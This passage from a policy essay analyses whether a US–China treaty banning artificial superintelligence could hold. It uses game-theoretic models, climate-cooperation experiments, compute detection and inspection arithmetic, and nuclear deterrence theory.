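When this holds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. When c is larger, it becomes a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find that a state's willingness to hold back depends on whether it fears disaster more than it wants to come first. If A is 1, B is 0 and x is 0.18, which is the paused state's chance against a racing equal in the Roussel model, restraint can hold when c exceeds 0.32. If c stands for a 15% chance of disaster, the disaster has to be about 2.1 times as bad as coming first is good, compared with 1.6 times in the Roussel model.

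The two models differ on what happens when one side has already started racing. In RAND's model, both countries will then incur c whatever the slower one does, so the slower one might as well speed up. The model has no equivalent of Safe Harmony. In the Roussel model, a lone pause helps a little because the cautious state might still win. It cuts the risk of disaster from 15% to about 12%, and because this benefit is small, C has to be very high before a state will pause alone.

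Abraham and colleagues include conflict between great powers among the dangers that c represents. In their model, a greater fear of war therefore raises c and can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. This helps to keep a treaty that both sides trust, but it cannot restrain a country that believes its rival has already accelerated.

Their second version lets countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Let p be the chance that it doesn't arrive in a given round, in which case each country collects some return on its ordinary AI work. If countries stick to one pace throughout, restraint is stable when

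((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < S − F,

where S is each country's return per round when both hold back and F is the return to one that accelerates alone. Suppose the temptation exceeds c by 0.1. If AGI is 90% likely not to arrive in the current round, S needs to exceed F by only about 0.01. If the chance is 50%, it needs to exceed F by 0.1. Restraint thus gets harder as AGI gets closer. And S may well be smaller than F, since a country that pushes ahead alone would probably have better products to sell in the meantime.

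The requirement is easier to meet if each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, much like Gan's threat to restart. With this threat in place and AGI far off, mutual restraint only has to bring better returns than mutual acceleration. But the threat needs reliable detection, and Abraham and colleagues warn that mistrust will probably persist without such detection.

Both models treat each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues note that an American party facing an election every four years may make choices that are bad for the country in the long run. Both models also assume that the two countries see the danger the same way, which is hard to believe given public statements. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that these too could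 create conditions for cooperation.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

The models use a fixed risk of disaster. In practice, a government would approach ASI in steps, without knowing which step would cause the disaster. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that this kind of uncertainty can stop people from holding back, even when they agree that the disaster would be terrible.

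Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg to play a game in groups of ten, without telling them it was about the climate. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost €15. Before buying, players announced a target for the group and a personal pledge, neither of them binding.

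Ten groups played each of four versions:

| What players knew | Groups that avoided disaster | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster below 150 chips, costing €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Disaster below 150 chips, costing €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Disaster below an unknown number from 100 to 200, costing €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both the number and the cost unknown | 0 of 10 | 80 |

When players knew the danger point, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and each of the two failures came from one player who bought far fewer. When they did not know it, most broke their pledges.

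The collapse happens because uncertainty makes a chip worth less to its buyer than its €1 price. When the danger point is known and the group is just short of it, one more chip saves its buyer €15. When the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200, a chip bought within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the payment, for a net loss of €0.80. The whole group gains €2 from the same chip, but no individual wants to pay for it.

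*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested the prediction that the incentive changes once the range is narrower than about 16 chips. When players knew that the danger point lay between 145 and 155 chips, four of ten groups made themselves completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. When the range was ten chips wider, from 140 to 160, every group met disaster.

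A warning that arrives late may not rescue cooperation. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. At first, players knew only that they had to contribute somewhere between $0 and $240. In the sixth round, some groups learned that the required amount lay between $108 and $132. The narrower range encouraged cooperation and lowered the risk of disaster, but not reliably. A vaguer warning, of $84 to $156, did neither.

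ASI resembles the versions of the game with an unknown danger point. Nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before people lose control of it, so a government can always tell itself that one more step is probably safe. It would keep the whole benefit of that step while other countries shared the risk. Talks might be easier between only two great powers, but each would still have this incentive, because the 16-chip limit in Barrett and Dannenberg's theory doesn't depend on the number of players.

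The comparison has limits. The players were mostly students risking small sums, and in the German experiments they made their real choice only once. Disaster struck if the group did too little, whereas a single ASI project could cause a catastrophe. The players also agreed that doing too little would bring disaster. Uncertainty about its cost did not reduce cooperation, but the cost was never below €10. A leader who thinks ASI is safe is more like a player who expects to lose nothing.

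The players also could not punish one another. Barrett and Dannenberg describe the disaster as a punishment imposed by nature, which deters people only when they know roughly where it starts. Otherwise, they argue, countries need penalties of their own, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Fear of war could serve the same purpose in an ASI treaty. But if nobody has said which step would start the war, a government may again decide that one more step is safe. This favours a treaty with a measurable limit and a stated response over one that leaves the threat unstated.

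### What American and Chinese leaders believe

Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful. Their evidence includes an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, polls in which most Americans worry about AI, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that year. Most of this evidence shows what researchers, voters and earlier governments thought. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

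Trump's statements suggest that he sees a large prize and a manageable risk. His administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is close to claiming that W equals 1. They also cite a September 2026 *New York Times* report whose headline attributes to him the view that a smart president is all the country needs to rein in AI. Before meeting Xi that month, he posted that "Super Intelligence" would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). Since he uses that term for all AI, the post is weak evidence of his views on ASI in particular.

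Xi talks more about control. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), delivered at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, he asked how people should "get along with thinking machines". He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and repeated that phrase at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But the Chinese account of the September talks referred to jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI, Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’*. A government can worry about people misusing AI without expecting AI to escape control.

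Xi has not proposed stopping either. In the July speech he compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with both speed and stability. He also objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security too far, probably referring to American export controls. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Rendall and colleagues still judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

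Public statements are weak evidence of private beliefs, because a government that is behind has a reason to praise restraint and one that is ahead has a reason to play down the risks. Still, in the Roussel model the leader is easier to persuade, while in 2026 the leading country's president is the more reluctant of the two. The difference between a pause and a ban may explain part of this mismatch. With a gap of 0.1, the leader keeps a 73% chance of winning after a mutual pause. A lasting ban would take that chance away, so the leader would give up more than the follower by signing.

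A leader who is more confident of controlling superintelligence needs a stronger reason to join the treaty. Suppose a president, much like the tempted leader in MIRI's example, thinks racing carries a 5% risk of disaster instead of 15% and expects the same boost in speed. If the two states were level, that president would join even a temporary pause only if C were above about 6.8. With C at zero, an expected loss from conflict of about 0.28 would have the same effect. Fear of war would therefore have to be such a president's main reason to join.

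Each government must also judge what the other believes. Suppose American leaders privately put C at 3, which is enough for them to join a mutual pause between equals, but think Chinese leaders put it at 1. The Americans will expect China to race whatever they do, and they will race too, because 3 is far below the 8.9 at which a state pauses alone. If Chinese leaders also put C at 3 but infer from Trump's public statements that American leaders put it at 1, both countries will race even though each would have kept the treaty.

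## Whether a breach would be seen in time

A government tempted to breach the treaty will fear a response only if it expects others to find out before the breakout point. Whether they would depends largely on how much hardware a secret project needs. Hyperion, a data centre that Meta announced in July 2025, is to have a capacity of one gigawatt and cover an area almost as large as Manhattan, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A government could not hide a site that large from satellites, though it could easily hide a rack of chips in a warehouse.

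MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets low limits. It bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations (single calculations) and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It also bans clusters more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so any government and thousands of companies could afford to break this rule.

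### What others can watch

Large data centres are recognisable in satellite images by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites reliably find those above about 10 megawatts, enough power for 10,000 H100s. In one test, a program that sorts satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. The cooling units for 1,000 H100s look like those on a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

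Electricity use is another clue, because AI chips can run day and night while most businesses close in the evening. Investigators can also follow chips from the few factories that make them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is. The same researchers, who looked only for large sites, had located buildings holding 15% of the total.

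Governments can also watch people. MIRI's drafters think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research that the treaty would ban, which is few enough for officials to interview many of them. A large secret project would also risk a whistleblower, though a small one would have fewer people who might talk.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as a treaty's limits get lower, finding hidden chips is the first part to fail. Inspectors at a declared site know which chips to watch, however few there are.

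### How large could a secret project be?

Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government tried to hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, others could not rule out its existence, although clusters near the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Their 10,000-chip figure for satellite detection rests on a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Hidden clusters of these sizes could do a lot of training. The times below are based on each chip performing about 8 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 40% of its rated speed.

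| Hidden cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 15 days | 4 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 35 hours | 5 months | 4 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 3.5 hours | 15 days | 5 months |

So a cluster at the edge of what satellites can find could break the draft's limit in a day and a half. Breaking the limit would not by itself produce ASI. The draft estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the limit, and the drafters chose a low number because nobody knows what scale is dangerous. If ASI needs 10^27 operations or more, a project with 10,000 chips would take years, and others would have a fair chance of finding it. If ASI needs far fewer operations, they probably wouldn't find the project in time.

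Chip tracking has a poor record so far. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's computing power. These chips aren't necessarily in secret facilities, and a treaty would bring much stricter tracking, with Chinese help. But the smuggling shows that sales records can give the wrong country for a chip. Plan A projects that 98.5% of existing chips would be tracked down, according to Astral Codex Ten. The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million would be about 300,000 chips.

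A cheat could also spread a project over many small sites. Developers usually train a model in one building because the chips constantly exchange updates. Newer methods let each site work on its own copy of the model and exchange updates only occasionally. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether electricity records would reveal a network of 16-chip sites in the United States. Each site would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 homes. A site with its own meter would stand out, so the cheat would have to hide it behind the meter of a business that uses at least five times as much power. About 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide one.

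A run of 10^26 operations would need about 130 of these sites for two years, and inspectors would need to find only one. If they visit a randomly chosen fraction f of the 235,000 possible hosts in that time, they miss all 130 with probability

(1 − f)^130.

This falls to 5% when f is about 2.3%, which requires fewer than 2,700 inspections a year. The American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000. Using twice as many sites for half as long would not help the cheat, because inspectors would have half the time but twice as many targets.

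Smaller runs are much harder to catch this way. A run of 10^25 operations needs only 13 sites, and finding one of them takes about 24,000 inspections a year. By the same arithmetic, a run just over the draft's limit would need two sites and about 91,000 inspections a year. A single 16-chip cluster is legal under the draft, so an inspector who found one would also have to show that it was working with others.

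There is some practical evidence that this kind of search works. In British Columbia, the utility BC Hydro compared readings across its network to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that each used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as a 16-chip site. The utility cut the thefts by more than 80%.

However, BC Hydro trusted its own meters, and Parshall's results also assume that the data from a country's own grid are genuine. If the Chinese government were cheating, it could give the United States false electricity records. It could also generate power off the grid, which Parshall leaves out. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, while the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred.

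MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* calls it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep a distributed operation secret. That is more plausible for a company hiding from its own government than for a great power hiding from a rival. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned it.

### A limit that has to keep falling

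As researchers improve their methods, developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. According to the draft, the amount needed falls about threefold a year. After three years, the same ability would take 1/27 as much computing power (3 × 3 × 3 = 27), so the limits would have to fall 27-fold to give the same protection. The threshold for banned training runs would have to drop from 10^24 operations to about 3.7 × 10^22, and the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one.

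If the limits stayed the same, then after just over four years a run of 10^22 operations, which the draft allows without approval, could produce what took 10^24 operations at the start. The drafters warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

The draft's restrictions on research would slow this decline. Parshall uses an estimate that methods would improve by only 50% a year under the restrictions, so the limit would have to fall about 3.4-fold in three years instead of 27-fold.

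Slower progress also gives inspectors more time. When chips and methods improve quickly, a long training run is pointless, because a later run with better ones will overtake it. Parshall calculates that the longest run worth starting would last about two years under the treaty, compared with about four and a half months at recent rates of progress. The inspection figures above allow the full two years, so if the research restrictions failed, inspectors would have to work much faster.

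Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate the drafters cite. They worry that a similar discovery could undermine the treaty with little warning, and a secret laboratory would have no reason to announce one.

### What satellites cannot show

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had made the discoveries separately, while testing unreleased models, and had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

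The discoveries could be valuable to a spy agency, but no satellite image or electricity record would have revealed them. An alert observer might have guessed something three days earlier, when the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to newer standards. A government that wanted to exploit such a weakness would try not to give even that hint.

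Submarines could also become easier to find. A paper from OpenAI describes a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. If that let one navy track another country's missile submarines, it would weaken that country's nuclear deterrent, and the research might look ordinary from outside. Neither advance would necessarily break a ban on ASI. But a government that expects its rival to make such discoveries may not feel safe even if the rival's data centres comply with the ban.

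Jason Ross Arnold made a broader form of this objection in AI Frontiers in August 2025, in reply to the MAIM proposal. He argued that states watching each other's AI projects could miss a real advance, such as a new model design, until it was too late, or could mistake ordinary work for a threat. In his example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service.

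Arnold's best evidence is DeepSeek-R1. Its developers spent far less than American companies did on comparable models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Arnold thinks governments should track algorithms, model designs and training data as well as chips and data centres. These leave few physical traces, so tracking them requires spies, and a spy who can see how a rival's model works can probably also steal it.

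Analysts who try harder to avoid one of Arnold's errors will make the other more often. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is cheating. If analysts raise the alarm in 80% of the years when it is and 10% of the years when it isn't, about 30% of their alarms are genuine. If they become more suspicious and those rates rise to 95% and 30%, they miss few breaches, but only about 14% of their alarms are genuine, and each false alarm could lead to sabotage by mistake.

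In a September 2025 reply, Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to ASI, not only one in which states threaten sabotage.

The reply fairly defends MAIM as an alternative to an unrestrained race, but it doesn't make secret advances any easier to see. A treaty would help with false alarms, because it defines a breach by things people can count. Analysts who saw a stockpile of chips could check whether the chips were on the register instead of guessing what China meant to do with them. The treaty would help much less with a discovery like DeepSeek's, which came mainly from better methods.

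### Where to draw a red line

AI abilities grow gradually, so there is no obvious event to trigger a response, and a state could exceed the treaty's limit in small steps. It might train a model with one and a half times the permitted computing power, call it an accounting error, then repeat this from the new level. Six such steps would take it to about 11 times the limit.

It would be hard to tell when a developer had reached an "intelligence recursion", the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja favour. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Nobody has said what share would justify sabotage. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and a foreign government could hardly have made it from outside the company.

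Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line need not be precise. They point out that laws often use words like "reasonable", which nobody defines exactly, and that people still obey these laws. States could start with a vague red line and clarify it through talks.

A vague threat can deter small steps better than a precise one. Suppose a state sees ten steps between keeping the treaty and building ASI, and values each step at 1 and a war at −40. If it knows that only the tenth step would trigger a war, it can safely take nine. If the trigger is equally likely to be any of the ten, the first step carries a 10% chance of war and has an average value of 0.9 − 4, or −3.1, so the state doesn't take it. A precise red line at the first step would deter too, but few would believe that a rival would certainly go to war over that step. The vague threat only requires the state to believe there is a 10%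 chance of war.

The weakness is that the state has to be sure a trigger exists somewhere. If it sees only a 20% chance that its rival would fight over any of the steps, the risk of war from the first step falls to 2% and the step's average value rises to about 0.2, so the state takes it. When no war follows, the state becomes more confident that later steps won't start one either.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend vagueness about what a state would do. Uncertainty about a rival's progress is more dangerous, because it can frighten a government into acting against a project that is nowhere near ASI. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger comes from a long period of technological ambiguity before human-level AI, since it gives states more time to misjudge each other. A treaty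 that held for decades would prolong that period, so it would need good inspections to keep governments from guessing at each other's progress.

### How much time there would be

The chance of timely detection, d in the opening calculation, depends heavily on how long breakout takes. Suppose others have a 10% chance of discovering a secret project each month. Their chance of finding it before breakout is 92% if breakout takes two years, 47% if it takes six months, and 27% if it takes three months.

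In the first numerical example, d had to exceed 0.4 if the cheat thought discovery had a 50% chance of provoking a forceful response. A six-month breakout time just meets that condition. But if governments needed two months to check the evidence and decide what to do, they would have to discover the project within four months. The chance of that is only 34%, which is too low for the threat to deter the cheat.

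MIRI's drafters admit that their treaty may leave the breakout time too short, because it lets countries keep using existing chips. A government that openly abandoned the treaty could start training at once. If countries instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The drafters decided that keeping the benefits of existing AI was worth the risk, provided that inspections were strong and governments were willing to act.

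AI that does research makes a breach harder to detect in time. It could speed up a secret project while reducing the number of people who know about it. It might also do much of the project's work using chips that the treaty allows for running existing models. The drafters hoped to stop AI development before this point. They write that once AI can substantially automate its own development, a treaty must control how people run AI systems as well as how they train them, which would require more intrusive inspections. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless development was deliberately and substantially slowed.

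Foreign governments also can't easily measure how far the leading developers are ahead of the others. Sebastian Raschka calculated on 3 December 2026 that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best models that American companies sell. In October, Epoch AI put the gap between downloadable and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The real gap may be wider, because American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released.

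Late detection is less dangerous when the gap between the two sides is small, because a government that discovers a breach after three months can restart from nearly the same level. This helps much less if the cheater has automated its research, since at ten times the usual pace, three months would yield two and a half years of ordinary work.

Inspectors would therefore have to catch a forbidden training run while it was still running. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that discovering a run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Daley wants equipment that reports continuously during training and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious results. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing such measures for a time of rapid AI progress.

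### Inspections that reveal too much

A government that keeps the treaty may still refuse the inspections that would prove it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this is the main reason arms control is so rare. In their account, which Katzke and Futerman use, monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the inspected country's security. If no arrangement does both, the two sides may prefer an arms race.

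Talks on banning all nuclear tests ran into this problem in 1963. As Daley describes, instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, where they could also spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

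Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, argue that the problem is worst when outsiders can't easily distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and the technology is part of many other activities. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has one purpose, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspectors who examine one may learn trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

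Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail for these reasons, but they consider ASI an easier case. They think an ASI project would need the very largest data centres, which look different from most civilian ones, and that nothing in the economy depends on ASI, because nobody has built it. A country could keep its military AI in separate buildings, away from the chips that inspectors visit. They add that ASI is so dangerous that governments would put up with losing some secrets.

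In a footnote they concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites, or if better methods greatly reduced the computing needed. Better methods have been greatly reducing it every year, and Parshall finds that splitting a run among several sites usually takes very little extra computing.

Katzke and Futerman's argument also fits some treaties better than others. Under a limit of 16 H100s, inspectors would have to watch almost every data centre with AI chips, including those that serve armed forces and spy agencies. Such a treaty would resemble the treaty on AI in general that they expect to fail. Daley lists what inspectors could learn, such as how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work. AI systems a few years from now might also extract more from records that seem harmless today, so a cautious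 government would hand over less.

Daley's remedy is monitoring equipment that reports only whether a site complies and lets the host check what it has recorded. Daley says it is conjecture whether this could work against a hostile state.

A higher limit would keep inspectors out of most sensitive places. If the treaty allowed unmonitored clusters of up to 10,000 H100s, satellites could do much of the monitoring. But a cluster just under that limit could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about five months. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the same cluster could train an equally capable model a year later in less than two months.

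## Whether the threat would be believed

Suppose American intelligence finds an illegal Chinese cluster while there is still time to stop it. The president must then decide whether to bomb it, knowing that China can destroy American cities. The threat has failed to prevent the breach, and carrying it out might do the United States more harm than living with the breach. If Chinese leaders expect the president to reason this way, they won't fear being caught. In the opening calculation, r is their estimate of the chance of a forceful response.

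### Schelling's answer

Nuclear strategists faced the same problem in the 1950s, when the United States threatened to respond to a Soviet attack on Western Europe even though doing so might have led to the destruction of American cities. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes a solution he calls "the threat that leaves something to chance".

He argues that people who make threats normally have to say that they will act. Someone who says "I may" admits to still having a choice, and the other side can guess what they will choose. The exception is a threat whose outcome the threatener doesn't fully control. In a crisis, forces go on alert, officers act on delegated authority, and a false alarm or misread signal can start a war that neither government chose. An aggressor that doubts its rival would deliberately choose war may still fear that one will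 start by accident.

Schelling imagines two people in a rowing boat. If one says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe it. Rocking the boat is more persuasive, because it might tip over whether or not anyone wants it to.

After a treaty breach, the United States could raise the risk of war without committing to bomb anything. It could put forces on alert, send ships towards China, or start cyberattacks on the cluster's power supply, and any of these steps might escalate out of control. Schelling adds that such a danger can exist even if nobody meant to create it, which makes his theory the best support for Katzke and Futerman's hope that the fear of conflict may be enough. But while Soviet pressure on Berlin raised tension by itself, a hidden data centre raises none until another government discovers it and reacts, so a government that expects no reaction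 to its cheating has no reason to fear a crisis.

The risk of war must also be large enough to deter the cheat and small enough for the other government to accept. Suppose the cheat would gain 10 from a successful breach and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. With a 0.4 chance of timely detection, it holds back if it believes discovery has more than about a 2.5% chance of leading to nuclear war. (The figure was 50% in the opening example because the loss from war was only 40.) Suppose the other government would lose 100 if the breach succeeded and 1,000 in a war, and that its response has an even chance of stopping the project. Responding is better for it than doing nothing if the chance of war is below about 5.3%.

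Any risk between 2.5% and 5.3% would therefore be large enough to deter the cheat and small enough to be believable. But if the cheat's prize is 30 instead of 10, deterring it takes a risk of about 7.3%, which is more than the other government would run. The larger the advantage the cheat expects from ASI, the harder it is to find a risk that meets both conditions.

It is also easier to deter a breach than to stop one. Schelling compares deterrence to parking a car across a road, which leaves the other driver to decide whether to collide. Once a data centre is running, the government that wants to stop it is in the other driver's position. Schelling says that to force a rival to stop something, a government often has to start the punishment and keep it up until the rival gives in. If a crisis carried a 1% chance of war each week, the cumulative risk would pass 5.3% within six weeks, and a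 cheat six months from finishing could hope to outlast the crisis.

A threat based on chance can stay credible after it is ignored, which gives it an advantage over a threat of deliberate retaliation. A government that expects deliberate retaliation and sees none learns that its rival was bluffing, but a month without an accident proves very little about the risk of one. Schelling compares this to Russian roulette, which is no safer for someone who has survived one round. So a state that approaches the treaty's limit in small steps may gain less confidence from each step if it fears an accident more than deliberate retaliation.

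Whether the threat would be believed depends on how easily governments lose control of a crisis. A roundtable from RJISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, notes that Schelling's strategy assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war. If leaders can usually stop a crisis when they want to, a country that breaks the treaty can wait for the other side to back down.

### Delaney's estimate

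Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has put numbers on whether China would act against an American ASI project and whether the United States would give way. There is no treaty in this scenario. Delaney's three premises, with the probability given to each, are:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI (70%).
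- If so, China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months (60%).
- If that happens, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Delaney multiplies these probabilities, treating them as largely independent, and gets about a 25% chance that such threats or attacks would slow AI by at least six months.

The best reason to expect an attack is that no American promise could reassure Beijing. The United States has sometimes overthrown governments it saw as hostile, and once it had a decisive advantage, nobody could hold it to a promise not to do so again. Delaney considers building such a promise into the AI by training it to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that Washington would restrict itself that much.

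Fear of American retaliation is the best reason to expect China to hold back. A missile strike would be especially risky because, according to Delaney, the United States seemingly couldn't tell whether China's long-range missiles carried nuclear warheads. Striking another country's civilian AI projects is also far outside what governments now consider acceptable, although cyberattacks are already common. Delaney's 60% figure covers every kind of attack, from hacking to nuclear weapons, and Delaney considers the milder ones much more likely. But the attacks China would be most willing to make are also the least certain to set the United States back six months.

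The United States might back down if China threatened to attack. Delaney argues that American voters care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about supremacy, and that a settlement in which both countries survive as great powers would give Washington most of what it wants. A China frightened enough to attack would probably also agree to limit its own AI. But hawks could call any settlement a surrender, and developers might carry on in underground or scattered sites. American leaders might also think China was bluffing, since it has a history of issuing "final warnings" and doing nothing.

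A treaty would make it easier for a government to back down, because it could present doing so as returning to an agreement it had already signed. But a government that had broken the treaty despite the danger would probably be more willing than most to take risks.

One problem with Delaney's arithmetic is that the 60% for an attack already includes a delay of at least six months, which happens whether or not the United States then backs down. By Delaney's figures, the probability of that delay is 70% × 60%, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that China causes the delay and the United States also backs down.

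The other problem is that the calculation treats China's decision to attack as independent of whether the United States would back down. Delaney acknowledges that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Suppose the United States would back down in 60% of cases, and Chinese leaders are fairly good at telling which, so they attack in 80% of those cases and 30% of the others. China still attacks 60% of the time, but an attack followed by an American retreat now happens in 48% of cases, compared with 36% under independence. Multiplying by 70% gives about 34% instead of 25%.

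The method would also count the theory's greatest possible success as a failure. If American leaders never started racing because they foresaw an attack, China would have nothing to attack.

The 42% is the closest of these numbers to r. In the opening example, an r of 42% would deter a cheat only if inspections were good. Even this overstates the deterrent, because the example assumed that any forceful response would lead to a damaging conflict, and much of Delaney's 42% consists of cyberattacks and sabotage, which might not.

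### A threat that the cheat can deter

In their joint article, Wildeford and Delaney raise the deeper objection that the country under threat can make threats of its own. They point out that the United States said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy, that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to take that into account even before hacking a data centre.

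They also describe how the United States could resist sabotage by threatening massive retaliation, protecting its data centres, and hiding how far its AI had progressed. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff in which neither side has explained its red lines. A government planning to break a treaty could do the same, although the preparations might reveal its plan.

A September 2026 argument showed how such threats and counter-threats might sound. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had published CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) the week before. The report recommends exercises to determine when and how the United States should intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes then said at an online event that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would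 justify extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres. 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026) reports that Stokes conceded such options could lead to all-out war, and that the American arms analyst William Hartung called the idea extremely reckless.

Hu Xijin, former editor of the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, replied that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. He wanted China to retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific and against targets in the United States, and to keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal. He said the purpose was to deter an attack by making the consequences clear.

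Neither Stokes nor Hu speaks for a government, so their exchange is weak evidence of what either country would do. But Hu's threat to retaliate is much firmer than Stokes's proposal to study the options. This fits Wildeford and Delaney's objection that it is easier to promise to retaliate than to promise to attack first.

Hu was also writing about defending Chinese AI, not attacking American AI. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, came closer to discussing an attack when he said that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", but he proposed to prevent it with open-source AI, according to *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). The forecasts cited here about Russia are American. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think it might even prefer preventive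 war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' best models.

Wildeford and Delaney also object that people see training an AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as outrageous, and that deterrence requires this to change. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to shift as governments grasp the danger, and compare this to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. A treaty would help by making the training run illegitimate, but a government that responded with force would still face the same risk of missile retaliation.

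### Would a rival accept being overtaken?

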